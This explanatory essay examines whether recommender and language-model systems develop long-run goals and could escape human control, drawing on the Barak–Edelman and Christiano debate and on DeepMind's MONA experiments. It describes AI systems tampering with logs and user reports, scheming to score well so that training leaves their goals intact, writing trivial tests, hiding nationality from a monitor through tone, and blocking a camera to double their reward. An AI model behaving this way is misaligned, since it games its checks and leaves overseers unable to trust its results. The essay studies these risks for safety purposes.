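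These models can clearly take a deadline into account, but that ability doesn't show how far ahead their own goals reach. Research on agents that learn to travel to a given destination illustrates the difference. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some agents trained on nearby destinations also got better at reaching distant ones. Their skill extended to longer distances, but the destination was still part of their instructions.

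Other results cast doubt on whether language models have a settled attitude to time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become consistently more willing to wait as the payment for waiting rose or the delay shortened. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. The models that handled such prompts correctly also favoured the future when they answered as AI decision makers. This last test comes closest to measuring a model's own horizon, but the question was hypothetical and the model had nothing to gain or lose.

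Experiments on models' internal activity give firmer results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found patterns of activity in Qwen3-4B that represent time horizons from seconds to centuries. Adding an artificial signal to this activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the same technique to make a model with 32 billion parameters more or less likely to choose a larger, later payment. A language model can therefore contain a representation of the near and distant future that affects its choices. A long-run goal would need something like this, as well as an outcome that the model was trying to bring about.

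### What would count as evidence in a deployed recommender

To show that a recommender had acquired a long-run goal of its own, researchers would first have to see it pass the two-part test by giving up reward within the session only when that brought a later benefit. They would also have to rule out two other explanations: selection by the company, and the reward signal, which would explain any such sacrifice by RLUR. The live tests at Netflix and Kuaishou could not do this because they compared whole systems.

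Suppose engineers train a new recommender, built on a language model, for the app that can open with a shouting match or a cooking lesson. Its reward is the number of minutes watched tonight, with no forecasts or weights based on later visits. The engineers test the first network they train, instead of choosing the one with the best retention from several. They run it on simulated users and tell it which ones, chosen at random, will lose their accounts at midnight. The network might show the shouting match to those users and the lesson to the rest, giving up 3 minutes tonight only when the user could return.

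The engineers should not retrain the network during this test. RLUR needs further training to adapt, but a network with its own goal should change its choice as soon as its input shows that an account is about to close.

There could still be an innocent explanation. People who are about to lose their accounts may prefer different videos, and the network may have learned this from human text. The engineers could check by asking it to predict tonight's watch time. If it predicted 10 minutes for the shouting match and 7 for the lesson in both groups, a belief about tonight's viewing would not explain why it chose the lesson for one group. They could also steer its representation of time, as Mráz and Shenk did. Pushing that representation towards the short term should make the network choose the shouting match without changing its predictions.

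Carlsmith proposes a broader experiment: train AIs on episodes of different lengths, then let them choose between coins now and more coins later to see how far ahead their concern extends. Engineers could do the same with otherwise identical recommenders whose training counted one, five or twenty sessions. If each recommender made sacrifices only for gains within about the number of sessions its training counted, the experiment would show no sign of an unlimited goal. If the one-session recommender also made sacrifices for visits months away, imitation and simplicity would become serious explanations.

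## Whether systems with short-run goals can threaten human control

If such tests found no long-run goal, an engineer would still have to ask whether a system needs one to escape human control. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that it does in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They considered a scenario in which powerful AI systems pursue long-run goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. They set aside the separate danger that people will use AI to harm each other.

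A long-run goal in their sense requires planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and around the reactions of many other people. Raising a company's value over a decade counts, but winning a game of chess, designing a bridge or picking shares for next week does not. By this standard, getting a user to return to an app is a short-run goal, and even Kuaishou's RLUR, with its horizon of about twenty sessions, has only short-run goals.

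### A contest between two firms

Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems with long-run goals may one day exist and may far surpass people at many tasks. But they doubt that such systems would beat people who had powerful AI of their own. Those people could use AI systems that work as engineers, scientists and security experts, doing work that someone can judge on its merits soon after it is finished. For humans to lose control, AI with long-run goals would have to dominate people and these AI systems together, not just outperform people as they are today.

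One illustration compares two competing firms. The first has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while the second is run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning and later check whether the share grew. In the second, the AI chief executive might choose a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a chess engine's queen sacrifice that makes sense only to someone who works through a vast tree of moves and replies. The strategy pays off only if the firm sticks to it for a long time, so the board has to trust the AI blindly.

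The AI-run firm wins easily only if such strategies bring large gains. Barak and Edelman think they don't, because business and politics are chaotic, meaning that small errors in knowledge grow until they make forecasts useless. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless after about 20 days. A rival with measurements ten times as accurate can forecast less than 7 days further ahead, and one with measurements a hundred times as accurate about 13 days further. Beyond about 33 days, all three do no better than the seasonal average. Skill therefore helps most at middle distances, where events are neither obvious nor hopeless to predict.

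Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. Edelman later agreed that this may be the weakest part of the essay. Running a firm also takes experience, charisma and luck, so boards that look for all of these will rarely choose the cleverest candidate, even if cleverness helps a lot. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest.

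The argument from chaos is stronger, but it applies best to plans fixed in advance. A captain who can't forecast next month's weather can still cross an ocean by correcting course each day. Someone who accumulates money, allies or computing power will also be better placed in most futures, even if they can't predict which one will happen.

A takeover might not need a long plan either. Critics of the essay suggested that an AI could rely on its advantage at short tasks, for instance by breaking into as many computers as possible. Barak answered that hacking is a well-specified task with verifiable results, so short-run AI should be good at it too, and defenders could use that AI to secure their systems first. His answer is plausible for computer security, but less so for other targets, such as people's judgement.

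### How developers might lengthen a system's horizon by accident

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied to the essay. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20%, which he did not find comforting. He agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone serious trouble. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one way for long-run goals to arise, in which developers want a long-range planner and train one. He described two other ways, in which developers want only short-run work.

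One begins with a company that trains an AI to write code.

1. The company can judge the code by reading it along with the AI's explanation, or it can run the code and see how much computing power it uses and what users report in the first hour. Running the code usually gives better results, so competition pushes the company towards judging by outcomes.
2. Training now rewards code that works, but also code that merely makes the outcomes look good, perhaps by altering logs, faking user reports or misleading users.
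3. The company discovers some of this tampering later, for example because users have stopped coming back. It labels those cases as failures and trains on them.
4. The AI may learn to leave the measurements alone. Or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will catch later. The second lesson requires it to care about what people will discover in the coming weeks, so the company has given it a longer-run goal by accident.

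This could happen even if the company only discarded bad systems and never trained on the failures. Christiano imagines that 95% of systems have short-run goals and tamper whenever that serves those goals, while 5% have long-run goals and behave well for now. If each round of checks removes nine tenths of the tamperers, the systems with long-run goals make up about a third of those left after one round and 84% after two.

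Engineers make a similar repair when they add return visits to a feed's reward because engagement within a session can mislead them. The danger is small with RLUR, which can only set eight ranking weights and can't alter the record of who came back. An AI that maintained the app's logging software could alter that record.

Edelman objected that the story assumes companies would ignore a problem that hurts them. He thought tampering would be very difficult to hide completely, and he expected some of the damage to show. He compared using such an AI to having a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts, which firms already spend money to avoid. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, but he thought a little extra training would usually make the visible problem go away, and that companies would be tempted to stop there. They disagree mainly about whether a company that loses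 money from a failure will look for the cause or only remove the visible problem.

Barak proposed dividing the work. One AI would propose a feature and name the metric it should improve. Others would write the code, test it and evaluate the launch, each with its own short-run objective, and people would judge progress on metrics they understood. He also suggested not training the AI that writes code on how the code performs in use, so that it would stay indifferent to those results. Christiano liked the idea of building such a system but was unsure how far it would work. He compared it to laypeople overseeing senior software engineers who care only about looking good today. The engineers could check each other's work, but the laypeople would still have to decide whom to believe when the engineers disagreed. Christiano "wildly" guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if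 developers kept using the methods of the time.

### Why short-run scores might not reveal a long-run goal

Christiano's other argument starts with a model that has picked up a long-run goal during training. If the model understands that training would change its goal whenever it scored badly, it has a reason to score well. Almost any long-run goal gives it this reason, but very few short-run goals give it a reason to score well. The obvious exception is the goal of scoring well for its own sake. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's goals are short-run. Testing it on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would have the same reason to do well on those. Carlsmith calls this scheming. Christiano called it speculative but plausible, and estimated a chance of about 25% that it would become a serious problem in time to matter and resist simple fixes.

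Edelman gave three reasons for doubt. Developers might be able to find the part of a system that represents its goal and push it towards the short run. A model with a suitable short-run goal might also score better, because training could teach it good habits over millions of examples, while a model with a distant goal would have to work out in each episode why scoring well served that goal. Hidden goals would also have to appear very consistently, because if only some powerful systems had them, people could use the others for defence. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a great deal, but only if people could tell the systems apart and the safe ones were useful enough to keep.

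Barak added that modern training is poorly suited to long-run goals. A large model needs a huge number of training steps, so developers have to score it on brief exchanges rather than wait years for each result. Christiano accepted that this would make AI worse at skills that only show over long periods. But he replied that a model could still learn about the distant future, since language models learn a good deal about long-run events just by predicting the next word. A little further training might then get a model to act on that knowledge.

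### The argument in 2026

Some of the essay's premises are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it widely to train language models over many steps. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams.

This progress doesn't refute the central claim, because Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at software. An agent can test its code as it goes, so even a long task provides plenty of quick feedback, whereas choosing a company's strategy for the next decade provides much less. But longer tasks do weaken the human chief executive's position, because an AI engineer becomes harder to supervise the more work it does between checks. Barak and Edelman's argument assumes that people remain in charge of their AI staff.

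### Narrow systems and easily measured goals

In 2019 Christiano described a more gradual way to lose control, which needs no hidden goals. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. He argued that as AI makes such optimisation more powerful, it could determine society's direction, while people's own reasoning about what they want loses influence.

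The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that narrow systems could threaten human control. He argues that to keep reported crime low while real crime rose, an AI would have to stop surveys from revealing the truth and overcome the objections of people who noticed. That would take reasoning about as general as a person's. But developers could probably train a system that capable to follow vague instructions, as people do, so they would not have to rely on crude measures such as reported crime. If the system deceived them instead, the danger would come from a capable agent with the wrong goals, which is a different problem from a narrow system optimising a crude measure.

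Ngo also thinks that competition puts less pressure on institutions than Christiano's story requires. The biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller disasters. These are reasons to expect institutions to resist, though they might not do so in time.

Ngo's exceptions include addictive newsfeeds, which he mentions as a plausible race to the bottom. He thinks narrow AI is unusually well suited to manipulation because there is plenty of data on how people react, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly, so old data stays useful. He expects AI-driven addiction to be a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, since people can learn about the risk and use tools to protect themselves.

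Ngo suggested to Christiano that Facebook's feed steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought even this claim was too strong. He said that unless the feed chose posts because they would polarise people later, it steered the world about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast. He thought A/B testing came much closer to steering the future, because a company that tested more people over longer periods would push the world towards whatever it selected for.

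Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how strong that push could become. Ngo argued that results which take a year arrive too slowly to shape a system much, and that most improvement comes from deliberate design and quick experiments. Christiano replied that if training can handle timescales from one second to one month, a factor of more than two million, then going from one month to two years is a small step. For feeds, the slow pace of year-long tests supports Ngo. Christiano's point would matter more for a system that could apply what it learned over a month to plans lasting years.

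### Agency as a matter of degree

Part of the dispute over Facebook's feed is about what deserves to be called an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no answer and list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, or how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it;
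- *directness of impact*, or how far it affects the world with no person in between;
- *goal-directedness*, or how far it acts as if its purpose were a particular measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*, or how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

In their example, someone who uses a search engine to write a literature review has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A more agentic system would need to be given only the topic.

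On this view, LinkedIn's feed ranker has a direct impact, because nobody checks its choices before members see them, but it has little of the other three characteristics. RLUR comes closer to long-term planning, because its training links decisions across sessions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic AI systems, uses the same four characteristics but describes planning as reasoning about a problem, making a plan and carrying it out step by step. RLUR does none of this, so whether it counts as a long-term planner depends on the description used. If a company told an AI agent to raise retention and let it change prices, notifications and the app's code, that agent would have much more agency than RLUR, even if its reward covered only one week.

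Barak and Edelman's argument depends mostly on the fourth characteristic, long-run planning, but the others can cause serious harm without it. For example, a system with direct access to a billion people can do widespread damage without a long-run plan. Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about harms that are delayed or spread across society. They also insist that calling a system an agent does not make its builders less responsible, just as an employer can be liable for what a badly chosen employee does.

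### Foresight from a supervisor

If training on later outcomes can teach a system to manipulate them, developers might look for another source of foresight. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind method, trains a system over a short horizon and gets foresight from a supervisor, which may be a person or another model. Each action earns its immediate reward plus the supervisor's estimate of how much it helps later. The team tested the method on multi-step exploits, in which an early action earns little by itself but sets up an undeserved reward later.

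One of the experiments closely resembles an example from Barak and Edelman, who imagined an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. They argued that if training rewarded each task separately, the programmer would not write a bad test today to make tomorrow's task easier. The DeepMind team trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards the tests when the code passes them, and the model trained this way learned to write correct but trivial tests. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on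 a separate set of good tests. The team repeated the training ten times with each method.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English than if the applicant was Welsh. When trained with MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

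The model's incentive to pass on information about nationality came from the reward for the final decision. The experiment doesn't show that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's data. Ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA with an ideal supervisor led to the trick 0.0% of the time and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

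### Approval compared with a retention bonus

MONA's reward has almost the same form as SHPI's, which adds a forecast of later visits. The two are equivalent when the estimates are perfect. The MONA paper proves that if the supervisor's estimate equals the value function of the best possible policy, the short-sighted learner finds that policy, for the same reason that SHPI works. If the estimate is instead the value function of an expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert.

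SHPI's estimate comes from a forecast fitted to what users did after past sessions, whereas MONA's supervisor shouldn't use the observed consequences of the system's actions. Suppose a video ends on a cliffhanger that brings people back the next day but leaves most of them regretting that they stayed up. A bonus fitted to return visits rewards the video. A supervisor who considers whether it was a good use of the evening can withhold approval, even if users would certainly return.

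In the loan experiment, the exploit returned when the team based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, because the summariser learned to influence the copy through tone. In a very similar way, SHPI's forecast estimates what a user will be worth if the old recommender takes over after this session. It therefore rewards any effect on the user that makes the old recommender more successful, whether or not anyone would approve of that effect.

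The MONA paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to riskiest. In the safest, the supervisor considers how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. The next methods, in order of increasing risk, are judgements of how useful a step would be to the AI, predictions by a more powerful forecaster, and simulations. In the riskiest, the supervisor waits for the real outcome and rewards the system accordingly, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A company that trained a model of "approval" on clicks or return visits would be moving towards this riskiest method.

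A MONA system can't discover a good strategy that its supervisor fails to recognise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as flattering the user or the supervisor. The team warns that it removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model might still pursue a long-run goal from another source. MONA therefore addresses Christiano's story about tampering much better than his argument about hidden goals. The researchers thought the method wasn't worth its drawbacks for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

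For a feed, the main difficulty would be supervision. Nobody can review billions of recommendations a day, so the company would need a model that imitated people's judgements. Heath tested learned approval in the grid task, using a model that predicted whether each move would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best version never used the trick, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so more training might help. More training might also bring back the trick, because an agent that mostly fails the task has had little chance to learn it.

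### What an assessor should find out

Someone assessing a deployed recommender can't settle the argument between Barak and Christiano, but can find out how much of it applies to that system. This requires knowing both how far ahead the system plans and what it can do. A horizon of twenty sessions is a modest concern in a system that sets eight weights, but a horizon of one session could be a serious concern in a system that writes to users or edits the software that measures its success. The company's public documents may not help much, since *The AI Agent Index* found that only 19.4% of the agentic systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

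| What to find out | Details to ask for | Risk it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | Whether it counts clicks, ratings, return visits or a supervisor's judgement, and whether the system can influence the measurement | Harm to users from a poor measure; tampering with the evidence |
| How long the company tracks outcomes | The discount factor and length of a step, any forecast of later behaviour, and how often real outcomes correct it | With a short period, harm that appears too late to count; with a long one, an incentive to create dependence or change what users want |
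| What selection operates outside training | Which metrics decide launches, how long tests run, and whether engineers fix the causes of failures or only train them away | Long-run company aims that users don't share; selection of systems that hide their failures |
| What actions are available | Whether the system sets weights, chooses items, writes messages, spends money or changes code, and who can stop it | The scale of any harm; loss of control, if it can act outside the app or interfere with oversight |
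| What the underlying model can represent | Whether it only predicts reactions or can also reason about the future, its own training and the people testing it | Hidden long-run goals; good test results that give false reassurance |
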